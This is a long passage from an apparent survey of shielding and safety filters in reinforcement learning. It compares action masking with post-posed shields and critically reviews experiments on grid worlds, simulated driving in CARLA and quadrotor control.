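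For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy consumption depend on the water level, with several local minima where a learner can get stuck. They trained Q-learning and SARSA, a similar algorithm that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next, each with and without a post-posed shield. All four learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed significantly less time.

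### Comparing the positions on one safe set

These experiments vary the ranking and the credit but not the shield's position. Krasowski and colleagues compare positions, using a safety filter for continuous systems instead of an automaton-based shield. They first compute a control invariant set, which has the same role as a winning region. From every state in this set, some command keeps the system inside it despite any disturbance within fixed bounds. A command is safe if every state it could lead to at the next step is in the set.

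Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection with the same safe set on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simplified quadrotor. They trained five algorithms on these tasks, with ten random seeds each. The algorithms were TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy and output continuous commands, a deep Q-network, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO.

The filtered learners never broke the safety rule, while the unfiltered ones still broke it after converging. In the quadrotor task, which showed the differences more clearly, random replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection, and it corrected fewer actions than projection. The corresponding figure for masking isn't directly comparable because it measures the size of the permitted set, not the number of corrections.

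Using one safe set removes the largest obvious source of bias, but the comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shield's position. Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a version of masking for continuous commands, which rescales every command into a permitted box that must have the same centre as the full range of commands. If commands run from −1 to 1 and everything from −0.2 to 1 is safe, the largest permitted box runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Masking therefore leaves out two thirds of the safe range, while a learner with a post-posed filter can use all of that range.

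This handicap doesn't affect an automaton-based shield, because a mask over a finite list of actions can allow exactly the safe ones. The deep Q-network and the discrete version of PPO chose from such a list, but the main result averages over all five algorithms. Random replacement also adds exploration, an advantage unrelated to where the shield sits. In the corridor example, random replacement makes the robot stop with probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 under a mask.

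Other comparisons don't give a consistent ranking. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Brosowsky and others in which masking converged slightly faster than projection. They also cite work on energy systems by Ceusters and others, where a fixed fail-safe action performed better than random replacement. In Krasowski and colleagues' own experiments, a fail-safe action with a penalty was among the best methods and simple to implement. The evidence therefore doesn't justify choosing a post-posed shield over a mask for learning speed alone.

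### Which credit scheme worked best

Krasowski and colleagues also compared four ways of assigning credit under replacement and projection in the quadrotor task, again averaging results over the five algorithms. They credited the proposed action without a penalty, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both actions with a penalty for the proposed one. They left out masking because a masked learner never proposes an unsafe action.

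Crediting the reward to the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both projection and replacement. It also earned more than the average unfiltered learner. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. One likely reason is that projection turns every command beyond the safe boundary into the same boundary command. All of these proposals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect how far each one was from safety. A penalty that grows with the distance from the boundary, which Krasowski and colleagues mention as an option, would indicate which way the learner should adjust its proposals.

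Crediting the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, helped only when the shield replaced actions by projection, and it reduced performance when the shield replaced them at random. So Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the executed action seems to depend on the replacement rule. A projected action is close to the one the policy proposed, but a random one may be unrelated to it.

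The benefit of the penalty also contrasts with the result on the 15-by-9 grid, where only a learner without penalties found the optimal path. That learner had only four possible moves and stored their values in a table, while Krasowski and colleagues trained neural networks, mostly on continuous commands. Part of the contrast may arise because a network can apply what it learns from a penalty in one state to similar states, while a learner with a table has to learn each state separately, but neither experiment tested this. A designer using a post-posed shield has good reason to try a penalty but can't assume it will help.

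### When blocking actions speeds up learning

The next experiments all compare action masks with unshielded learning. They can show whether shielding helps, but they provide no evidence about the shield's position in the learning loop.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a grid with buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to collide with the first, and the shield blocked every action that could lead to a collision. The drone learned with a version of PPO that accepts action masks, using the software's default settings. It received a reward at the goal, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward,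 after many collisions.

Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in a similar task. In one of their MiniGridSafe grid worlds, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. Over five runs, masked PPO with a risk threshold of 0 quickly learned to reach the goal, while unshielded PPO never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

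In another MiniGridSafe environment, slippery tiles next to lava push the agent north or south with probability 0.1. With a shield threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in, so someone watching only the reward curve could have mistaken it for a safe agent.

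In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) examined why shields help, using six grid-based tasks in which the agent observes only part of its surroundings and rarely earns a reward. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past observations and actions, and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of those states it is in. The shield requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

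In a task called Obstacle, an agent acting randomly without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, and 95% of its episodes ended with a large negative reward. With the shield, a random agent reached the goal after about 47 steps, so a shielded learner encounters the reward for reaching it almost from the start. The shield especially helped REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy only after complete episodes.

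An unshielded learner can also become too cautious. In a task called Avoid, the agent has to get past a moving robot. Without a shield or extra information, it learned to wait in a corner that the robot couldn't reach. Its average reward was −100, although the best possible policy would have earned 991. A shield removes the danger, so the agent has less reason to wait.

Carr and colleagues tested whether the learner benefited from having actions blocked or just from the information in the shield's model. They gave some learners the set of possible states as an extra observation, with and without the shield. The extra observation helped, but the shield helped more, and only the shield prevented violations. In Obstacle, a shielded learner without the extra observation needed about 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its position, while one with it was much faster.

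They also tested easier versions of the tasks to see how much of the shield's benefit would remain. When the agent could observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Adding intermediate rewards sped up early learning but sometimes led to worse final policies. Shielded learners earned more reward than the corresponding unshielded ones in every version. The shield therefore helps most when rewards are rare and the agent can't easily learn from its mistakes.

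The speed-up is less general than it looks because these shields enforce a "reach-avoid" requirement, which means that they block unsafe actions and also actions after which the agent could no longer be certain of reaching its goal. Carr and colleagues illustrate this with three regions, of which one is harmless but has no way out, one always leads to the goal, and one carries a small risk of failure. An agent that chooses at random enters the one that leads to the goal in only a third of its episodes. The shield blocks the other two, whereas a shield that enforced only safety would block just the risky one and let the agent get stuck in the harmless one.

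### When shielding slows learning or lowers the reward

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, give a general argument that blocking unsafe actions should speed up learning. Their filter checks a list of forbidden actions that the user writes by hand, so it isn't automaton-based, but the argument doesn't depend on that. They assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward. No optimal policy would then contain such an action, so blocking it shortens the search without excluding any optimal policy.

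That assumption fails when an action may or may not lead to an accident. In a second grid world from Könighofer and colleagues, wind could blow the delivery drone into a building. The wind's direction varied from cell to cell, and it had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The learner was again masked PPO. The shields applied thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 to the risk over the next 20 steps.

The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. The two shields that permitted some risk ruled out the most dangerous routes but still allowed the useful one between the buildings, and they led to faster learning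 and higher reward than either the zero-risk shield or no shield.

This supports permitting some risk during training in a simulator, where a crash does little harm. It is a weaker reason to permit risk on a physical drone, where the permitted risks can add up over many decisions, as in the earlier four-step chain.

A shield can also have little effect because it blocks few actions. In Evade, another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the shield often placed no restriction on the agent. When it did, the agent could usually take another action that was just as useful. An unshielded agent rarely experienced the collisions that the shield prevented. An agent acting at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so even the shielded learner waited a long time for its first reward. Its final performance was only slightly better than the unshielded learner's.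 In the video game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues likewise found that a shield prevented violations without changing the learner's score.

Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways a shield could slow learning. An agent that never enters dangerous states may miss experience that would help it learn the task and generalize. A post-posed shield can also limit exploration by repeatedly overwriting the actions the learner selects. They suggest substituting a similar action, or the learner's second-ranked action, to reduce this effect.

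Shielding doesn't fix an algorithm that struggles for other reasons. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, two versions of the deep Q-network had trouble finding the optimal policy even with a shield and extra information about possible states.

### Removing the shield after training

Because shields can help learning, a designer could use one only for training. They might want to remove it afterward because it is too cautious, or because the policy is easier to verify without an additional program. The proofs no longer apply once the shield is removed, so whether this works has to be tested in experiments.

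A masked learner is poorly prepared for the change. In the corridor example, nothing corrects the value of accelerating at (2, 1) while the mask blocks that action. If that value is 15 when training ends and the value of holding speed is 10, the robot will accelerate into the trap the first time it reaches (2, 1) without the mask.

Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes in each of their six tasks and compared four conditions. In one condition, they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. In another, they started at that point to gradually lower the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. The gradual version lets the learner try some unsafe actions and receive the negative reward while the shield still blocks others. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

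| Condition | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, the learner still earned more reward than one that had never had a shield, because it already knew how to reach the goal. But it often violated the rule. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations must have occurred in the remaining 4,000, a rate of about 47%. The learner that never had a shield violated the rule in 63% of its episodes.

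Gradual removal worked much better, and the learner earned close to the same reward as a permanently shielded one. The low violation count during learning makes this method look somewhat safer than it was, because the shield was still blocking some unsafe actions as it faded out. The drop from 502 violations to 5 after learning is stronger evidence that the policy itself had become safer.

The drawback of gradual removal on a physical robot is that the robot learns to avoid unsafe actions by taking a few of them. A post-posed shield with a penalty avoids this, because the learner finds out which proposals are unsafe without carrying them out. Krasowski and colleagues measured low intervention rates with penalties, which suggests that such policies rely less on the shield, but a low rate isn't enough to make removal safe. The corridor robot decides twice a second, so if its shield intervenes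 in one decision out of a thousand, removing it would expose the robot to an unsafe action about once every eight minutes.

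## Driving decisions in simulation

In most of the grid worlds described so far, the shield's model and the simulator were nearly identical. Driving is a harder test because cars have momentum, sensor readings arrive late, and other road users make their own decisions. The designer has to include an assumption about how those people behave in the abstraction, and the results depend heavily on it.

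The designer can treat another road user as an adversary who may do anything within stated physical limits. A pedestrian near the kerb may then step out at any moment, so the car has to slow down when it passes one, much as the corridor robot did under the rule about people. The designer can instead assign probabilities to the pedestrian's movements and accept a small risk, or assume that everyone follows traffic rules, such as giving way when turning. These assumptions usually let the car drive faster, but a guarantee based on traffic rules doesn't hold if a driver breaks them.

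The safety rules in most of these experiments only forbid collisions or leaving the road, although Alshiekh and colleagues mention staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit as possible rules for a self-driving car. The abstraction tracks distances and speeds, and the experiments make little use of the automaton's memory.

### A car on an empty block

Alshiekh and colleagues trained a car to drive clockwise around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels, with no other traffic. A deep Q-network received the car's position and the sine and cosine of its heading, and chose a new heading. The car received a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. After a crash, it received a penalty and started again.

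The shield received only which side of the car, if any, was less than 60 pixels from a wall. This was enough because a car heading straight for a wall moves less than 25 pixels closer to it while turning parallel.

The unshielded car's reward rose over time, but it was still crashing at the end of the experiment. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how often the shield intervened. The car always moves at the same speed, so the shield couldn't make it brake, and the experiment can't measure how much performance a car would lose to shielding if it had to stop for others.

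### Following another car

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) trained a simulated car to follow another car without hitting it or losing track of it. They used a theorem prover to prove that a model of the car stays safe whichever permitted action it takes. From the proof they derived two run-time monitors, which they used instead of an automaton-based shield. One monitor removes actions outside the permitted set. The other compares the car's observed motion with the model's equations and lets the learner take any action if the two disagree. A shield in the paradise state likewise stops blocking actions once its abstraction has failed.

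The main condition is a continuous version of the corridor calculation. Let r be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which it changes, which is negative while the follower is catching up. The follower can change v at a rate of −B to close the gap or A to widen it, and T is the longest time between decisions. It may choose to close the gap only if

r + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0.

The first three terms give the gap after T seconds, and the last term is the distance the follower then needs to stop catching up. If A and B are both 2 metres per second squared, T is one second, and the follower is catching up at 2 metres per second, the gap must be at least 7 metres.

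The lead car has no actions of its own in this model. The follower controls the relative acceleration directly, so the lead car can't brake unexpectedly. Fulton and Platzer trained an ordinary Q-learner with and without the monitors, then ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Learner | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
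|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored car never crashed, but it fell behind the lead car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that monitoring led to significantly fewer cases of falling behind, but their figures show more than five times as many. The monitored car did follow steadily more often. The comparison is also weak because the unmonitored learner hardly learned anything. It crashed from 10,644 starting states after 1,000 training steps and from only slightly fewer after 100,000.

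Fulton and Platzer also tested what happens when the model is wrong. At each step, the simulator had a 5% chance of shifting the cars' relative position by two units, a shift the model doesn't allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the unmonitored one from 10,561. When the chance of a shift rose to 50%, the monitored policy crashed from 41 starting states. This suggests that small errors in the model don't immediately make the monitor useless, although the car usually drops far behind and so has few chances to crash.

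### Staying on a race track

Yang, Marra and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) found that a filter can do harm even with perfect sensors. One of their tasks was Car Racing, a game in which an agent must drive around a track without touching the grass. They compared two methods that do not solve a safety game, their own and a deterministic filter that rejects every action its sensors indicate is unsafe.

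Their probabilistic logic shield uses hand-written rules with probabilities attached. It doesn't block actions but makes the risky ones less likely:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe).

Here π(a) is the policy's original probability of choosing action a, and P(safe) is the average safety of its actions, weighted by those probabilities. Yang works through an example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). A car detects an obstacle ahead (a red light) with probability 0.8. One rule gives a crash probability of 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The policy's average safety is 0.592, so the method reduces the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.592, or about 0.24.

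The car in this example would still accelerate towards a probable red light about a quarter of the time, even though braking carries no risk in the model. A probabilistic shield with any reasonable threshold would block the acceleration. Yang and colleagues reduce the risk further during training by adding a penalty for unsafe policies to the learning objective.

Each agent was trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds, and violations were counted from the start of training. In Car Racing with perfect sensors, the paper's method led to 50.2% fewer violations than unfiltered PPO. Compared with the same baseline, the deterministic filter led to 18% more violations, and a version of that filter that occasionally let any action through led to 37.8% fewer.

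Yang and colleagues attribute the deterministic filter's failure to its sensors, which detect nearby grass but don't capture the car's inertia. The corridor example had the same problem. They argue that when the sensors can't provide enough information, the agent has to try some unsafe actions to learn how the car behaves. The filter may also have interfered with learning because it changed the policy's actions and PPO's updates didn't account for the change. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

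A related test in a version of Pacman supports the explanation based on inertia. When Yang and colleagues extended their probabilistic method's look-ahead from one step to two and then three, its normalized violation score fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.57. A safety game that includes speed can account for as many future steps as necessary, so the Car Racing result is evidence against leaving speed out of the model, not against automaton-based shields in general. With perfect sensors, the probabilistic method's average return across the study's three games was 0.5% higher than unfiltered PPO's.

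### Turning left across traffic

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) used a probabilistic shield at an intersection without traffic lights. The car had to turn left while avoiding another car, a pedestrian, or both. It could brake hard or moderately, hold its speed, or accelerate.

The model combines traffic rules with probabilities. The other car yields to crossing pedestrians, and to other vehicles when turning left, and otherwise follows a standard model of how drivers keep their distance. At each step, the simulator randomly adds −1, 0 or 1 metre per second squared to the car's acceleration. The pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, with a random change of −1, 0 or 1 metre per second. If a road user is absent, one appears at the next step with probability 0.7. The shield receives every road user's position,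 speed and route, so its input always shows when another car is about to turn.

The rule is

¬collision U goal,

where U means "until". The car must not collide before it reaches a point 20 metres beyond the intersection. Strictly speaking, this isn't a safety specification, because it also requires the car to arrive eventually. The shield permits an action if the car could still satisfy the rule afterwards with a probability above 0.9999, provided it drove as safely as possible from then on. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one available.

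Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 metres per second. This gave 204 states for the learner's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. A joint model would have had over 23 million combinations, so for the scenario with both road users they computed one shield for the other car and another for the pedestrian, and permitted only actions that both shields allowed. Combining shields this way can leave no permitted action, because the learner's car might have to accelerate to avoid one road user and brake to avoid the other. In that case they use hard braking, which they state is always safe in their scenario.

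The researchers trained a deep Q-network with and without the shield and ran each policy 10,000 times. They also tested a hand-written driving policy and a car that chose randomly among the permitted actions. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps needed to complete the turn.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
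| Learned, no shield | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Learned, with shield | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |
| Random, with shield | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |

The random car shows that the shield doesn't depend on a sensible policy. The hand-written policy's collisions also show that the intersection was not trivially safe. The shielded learner took 28% longer than the unshielded one when both road users were present, but was 24% faster when there was only a pedestrian. Bouton and colleagues don't report how often the shield restricted the learner's choice.

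They also tried to make the unshielded learner safer by increasing its penalty for collisions. No setting they tried matched the shielded learner's combination of safety and speed, and with the largest penalty the car never left its starting position.

Bouton and colleagues' shield applies the risk threshold separately to each decision, so it does not support their claim that the trained policy satisfies the rule with the chosen probability. The risks can add up across decisions, as in the earlier four-step chain. If the car used the full allowance of 0.0001 at each of about 28 steps, its total collision risk would be nearly 0.3%, rather than the intended 0.01%.

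The simulations can't rule out collisions either. With no collisions in 10,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might occur with more simulations, though they believe the requirement is strict enough to prevent them in this environment.

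### Late observations in CARLA

The shield at the intersection received up-to-date positions, but a real car needs time to collect and process sensor data. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) included this delay in the safety game and tested the resulting shields in CARLA, a driving simulator with continuous vehicle dynamics.

If observations arrive δ steps late, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the car's own actions since then, but not the actions of other road users. It permits an action only if the car can stay safe in every state that the traffic could have reached. In the dry corridor, the delay would be harmless because only the robot moves, and the shield could calculate its position from its past actions. On a road, the last observation might show another car driving at 10 metres per second. If the other car can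 accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, then after 1.5 seconds it may have travelled anywhere from 12.75 to 17.25 metres, and its speed may be between 7 and 13 metres per second.

A simple way to solve the delayed game is to add the list of pending actions to each state. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, this creates 27 versions of every state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead use an existing algorithm that first solves the game without a delay and then increases the delay one step at a time. If the car can't guarantee its safety from a state under a short delay, it can't do so under a longer one, so the algorithm removes that state before increasing the delay again.

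They propose two rules for choosing a replacement when the driver's action is unsafe. Both assign a value to each state:

- The controllability of a state is the longest delay, up to a preset limit, with which the car can still stay safe from there.
- The robustness of a state is the smallest number of steps that lead from it to an unsafe state.

Because the shield doesn't have the current state, it averages each safe action's value over all states the car might be in and picks the action with the highest average. The choice of rule affects only how often the shield must intervene later. The driving experiments used robustness.

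Cano Córdoba and colleagues modified CARLA's built-in autonomous driver to drive more recklessly. This driver did not learn during the experiments, so the experiments test whether the shield can correct a fixed, bad driver and provide no evidence about learning with a shield.

In the first scenario, two cars approached an intersection without signals. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing, up to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed, up to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. This gave about 1.1 million combinations. Every half second, each car could accelerate, brake or coast. The other car was an adversary that could choose any sequence of these actions. To allow for the difference between the model and CARLA's physics, the designers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power.

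The paper's definition of a collision counts a state as unsafe whenever the two cars are equally far from the crossing, even if both are still 50 metres away on different roads. Some interventions may therefore have prevented situations that were not dangerous.

Without a delay, the shield made the car brake continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, the car braked earlier and the shield often switched on and off, because it guarded against worst-case behaviour that then didn't happen. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the cars' positions and speeds across several dangerous situations and observed no collisions.

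The second scenario involved pedestrians at a crosswalk, each of whom could move 1 metre in any direction every half second. The rule forbade the car from driving faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. Hitting someone at walking pace would therefore not break the rule. With longer delays, the shield intervened at greater distances. Rounding errors between CARLA and the model sometimes put the car in a state from which the shield had no safe action, but the car never broke the rule.

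The paper doesn't report the number of runs in either scenario, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the collision rate. It also doesn't report the collision rate for the reckless driver without a shield. The results show that the shield worked as intended in the tested situations, but not how many crashes it prevented or how much time the car lost.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured lost progress in a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

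| Delay in steps | Treasures, robustness rule | Treasures, controllability rule | Interventions, robustness rule | Interventions, controllability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With the robustness rule, a three-step delay reduced the number of treasures the robot collected by 37% and increased interventions by 34%. The controllability rule led to fewer interventions at shorter delays but hardly changed the number of treasures. Longer delays also make the shield slower to compute. For the two cars at the intersection, computation time rose from 1.5 seconds with no delay to 167 seconds with a three-step delay, according to a poster by Cano Córdoba and colleagues.

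A Virginia Tech thesis, *Safety of Self-driving Cars* (2020), had already applied a delay-aware shield to lane keeping. The delay was the time the neural network steering the car needed to produce each output. The shield predicted the car's motion during that time and corrected outputs that would break the rule. The thesis reports that this worked in a simulator and on a small truck.

### Learning to drive in CARLA

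Zoon's 2021 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a driver in the CARLA simulator instead of correcting a fixed one. It used a double deep Q-network in two scenarios. In one, the car had to learn to drive straight along an empty road. In the other, it also had to avoid hitting other vehicles.

Zoon built two post-posed safety filters, neither of which uses an automaton. The "Safety Checking Shield" predicts the state an action would lead to and checks whether that state is safe. The "Safe Initial Policy Shield" starts with a driving policy already known to be safe. It permits actions within a range of that policy's choice, and the range depends on how safe the current situation is.

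With either filter, the car had no collisions during or after training. Its average speed was about the same as with the unfiltered network, or higher. Zoon then tested two ways of teaching the network to avoid proposing unsafe actions: adding artificial experiences to its training data and changing its loss function. Both worked, which fits the earlier evidence that a learner behind a post-posed filter can benefit from feedback about its unsafe proposals.

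A straight road is much easier than an intersection because the main danger is the vehicle ahead. For lane changes, Zoon describes two earlier methods that give the learner a set of safe actions. Chen and others' method weighs the probability of a collision against the drawback of slowing down. Krasowski and others' method predicts the motion of surrounding vehicles and removes unsafe actions, and a verified fail-safe controller takes over when no safe actions remain. Zoon notes that all the driving methods he reviewed had been tested only in simulators and only in specific traffic scenarios.

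### How much zero collisions can prove

The proofs for classical shields already rule out collisions if the abstraction is correct and the shield receives true positions. Collision-free tests are therefore mainly evidence that the software, the translation from continuous positions to grid cells, and other parts the proofs leave out work correctly. This evidence is stronger in CARLA than in the intersection experiment of Bouton and colleagues, where the simulated traffic followed the same rules and probabilities as the model.

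One could defend these experiments as tests of only the decision layer, the part of the system that chooses when to brake or cross. If a car with a camera hits a pedestrian, the cause could be the camera, the software that recognizes people, or the shield. Giving the shield true positions rules out the first two. This justifies leaving perception out of the test, as long as nobody presents the result as the collision rate of a complete car.

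A simulation should not make the other road users obey the model, because assumptions about their behaviour are part of the decision layer. In the model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second along either axis of the road, which a running person can easily exceed. The other car brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared, although ordinary cars can brake several times harder. Underestimating how hard the shielded car can brake is cautious, but doing the same for the other car is risky, because that car might stop in the middle of the crossing just as the shielded car tries to pass behind it.

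A stronger test of the decision layer would keep the true positions but include pedestrians who run and drivers who brake hard or fail to give way. It would also report how many of these situations end in a collision without the shield. Fulton and Platzer's random position shifts come closest to this, and they produced a few crashes.

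## Simulated quadrotors and robot teams

A car can stop and stay where it is, but a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, falls unless it keeps adjusting its rotors. An automaton-based shield is poorly suited to checking those adjustments and works better on higher-level decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next or which zone to avoid. Teams of robots are harder to shield because the number of states in the shield's model grows exponentially with the number of robots.

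### Which flight decisions suit an automaton

Twelve numbers describe a quadrotor's motion: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10¹² states, but the intervals are still too coarse for balancing. If the tilt runs from −90 to 90 degrees, each interval is 18 degrees wide, while a drone that rotates at 90 degrees per second and receives a command every 0.02 seconds turns only 1.8 degrees between commands. The abstraction records the interval but not the exact angle, so it has to allow for the drone either staying in the interval or crossing into the next one. The same applies to the rate of rotation, so a correction may appear to have no effect. In the safety game, the environment can then keep choosing the worse outcome, and there may be no state from which the drone can be guaranteed to stay upright.

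Waypoints don't have this problem because there are few of them, flying to one takes seconds, and the rules about them often depend on where the drone has been, which an automaton can record.

The shield then relies on the autopilot to fly the approved route, so the abstraction must allow for the tracking error. Suppose the autopilot keeps the drone's estimated position within 1 metre of the line between two waypoints, the estimate is off by up to 0.5 metres, and the drone extends 0.3 metres from its centre. The abstraction may then connect the two waypoints only if every building is more than 1.8 metres from the line. Timing rules also need a margin, because a strong headwind can make a step last much longer than planned. A rule that the drone must leave a zone within two steps limits its time there only if each step has a maximum duration.

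### A surveillance mission with fifteen waypoints

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, designed shields for a surveillance drone. A human operator gives high-level orders, a planning program turns them into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before the autopilot receives it. The map has 15 waypoints and six rules:

- The drone may fly only between directly connected waypoints.
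- It may not stay where radio contact is unreliable.
- It must leave a restricted zone within two steps.
- It may not visit a possible adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
- It must visit certain waypoints within seven steps of a ground sensor reporting a possible target.
- It must return to its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery warning.

A shield can easily correct a single waypoint, but the correction can put the drone out of step with its planner. In one example, the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone, and the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner still has the drone at 12 and next orders it to 13. No direct route leads there from 15, so the shield sends the drone to 14. If the operator then orders a return to 12, the drone has to go back through 15, and it can stay one step behind indefinitely.

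An earlier type of shield, called k-stabilizing, guarantees that each deviation ends within k steps, whatever the planner does. No such shield exists for this mission, so Humphrey and colleagues introduced admissible shields. When it is possible to guarantee a limit on how long a deviation lasts, an admissible shield guarantees the shortest one. Otherwise, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the planner's later commands happened to help. For example, if the drone is at 14 while the planner assumes it is at 13, a command to wait at 13 gives the drone time to get there. Admissible shields can also recover when the planner makes a second mistake before the first deviation has ended, which k-stabilizing shields don't allow for.

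The computation starts with the usual safety game. After a forbidden command, a monitor tracks every state that the planner could be assuming, and later commands may rule some of them out. The shield then plays a second game, which it wins if every recovery phase ends. Where it can't force a win, it follows a strategy that could still win with the planner's help. Tracking sets of states makes the worst-case computing time exponential in the number of states of the safety automaton.

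Rules that count steps therefore make the automaton larger and the shield slower to compute. On the 15-waypoint map, the rule about connected waypoints produced an automaton with 16 states, and the shield took 12 seconds to compute. Adding the low-battery rule raised these figures to 115 states and 690 seconds. None of the reported shields enforces more than four of the six rules at once.

Humphrey and colleagues didn't train a policy or simulate the drone's flight, so their results concern only the logic of the mission. The recovery problem matters more for a planner that keeps following an old plan after a correction than for a learned policy that chooses each command based on the drone's observed position.

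### Filtering a quadrotor's thrust

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) uses a reachability-based safety filter for the fast decisions that an automaton handles badly. The filter computes a set containing every state the drone could reach under any available command, accounting for bounded disturbances. The description of this set records which states each command could lead to, so the filter can identify commands that might take the drone into a forbidden region. If the policy proposes one of them, the filter replaces it with the closest safe command.

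One test used a 27-gram quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two thrust commands. The filter looked 0.5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.02 seconds. The quadrotor's task was to track a path that ran partly through a region it was forbidden to enter.

Kochdumper and colleagues trained three agents. The baseline agent received no information about the forbidden region, the second received a penalty for entering it, and the third trained with the filter.

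| Agent | Training steps until convergence | Violations during training | Violations in the final flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400,000 | yes | yes, but none with the filter added |
| Penalty | 2 million | yes | yes |
| Trained with the filter | 400,000 | none | none with the filter on |

The penalty made learning five times slower and didn't keep the drone out of the forbidden region. Adding the filter to the baseline agent after training kept the drone out, but the agent trained with the filter flew a smoother path. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a policy benefits from training with its safety filter.

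The simulation doesn't justify Kochdumper and colleagues' conclusion that the filtered agent could also train directly on a physical drone. It caps the disturbance to each linear acceleration at 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, and a light breeze would probably push a 27-gram drone harder than that. A physical drone would need disturbance limits based on measurements.

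The basic filter also guarantees safety only until the end of its planning horizon. A drone that flies towards a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 1.6 metres to stop, but it covers only 1.375 metres in the first half second of braking. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, a half-second plan would therefore look safe, although the drone can't avoid the wall. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end with the drone stopped in a safe place. An automaton-based shield doesn't need such an addition, because its winning region already excludes states where a collision has become unavoidable.

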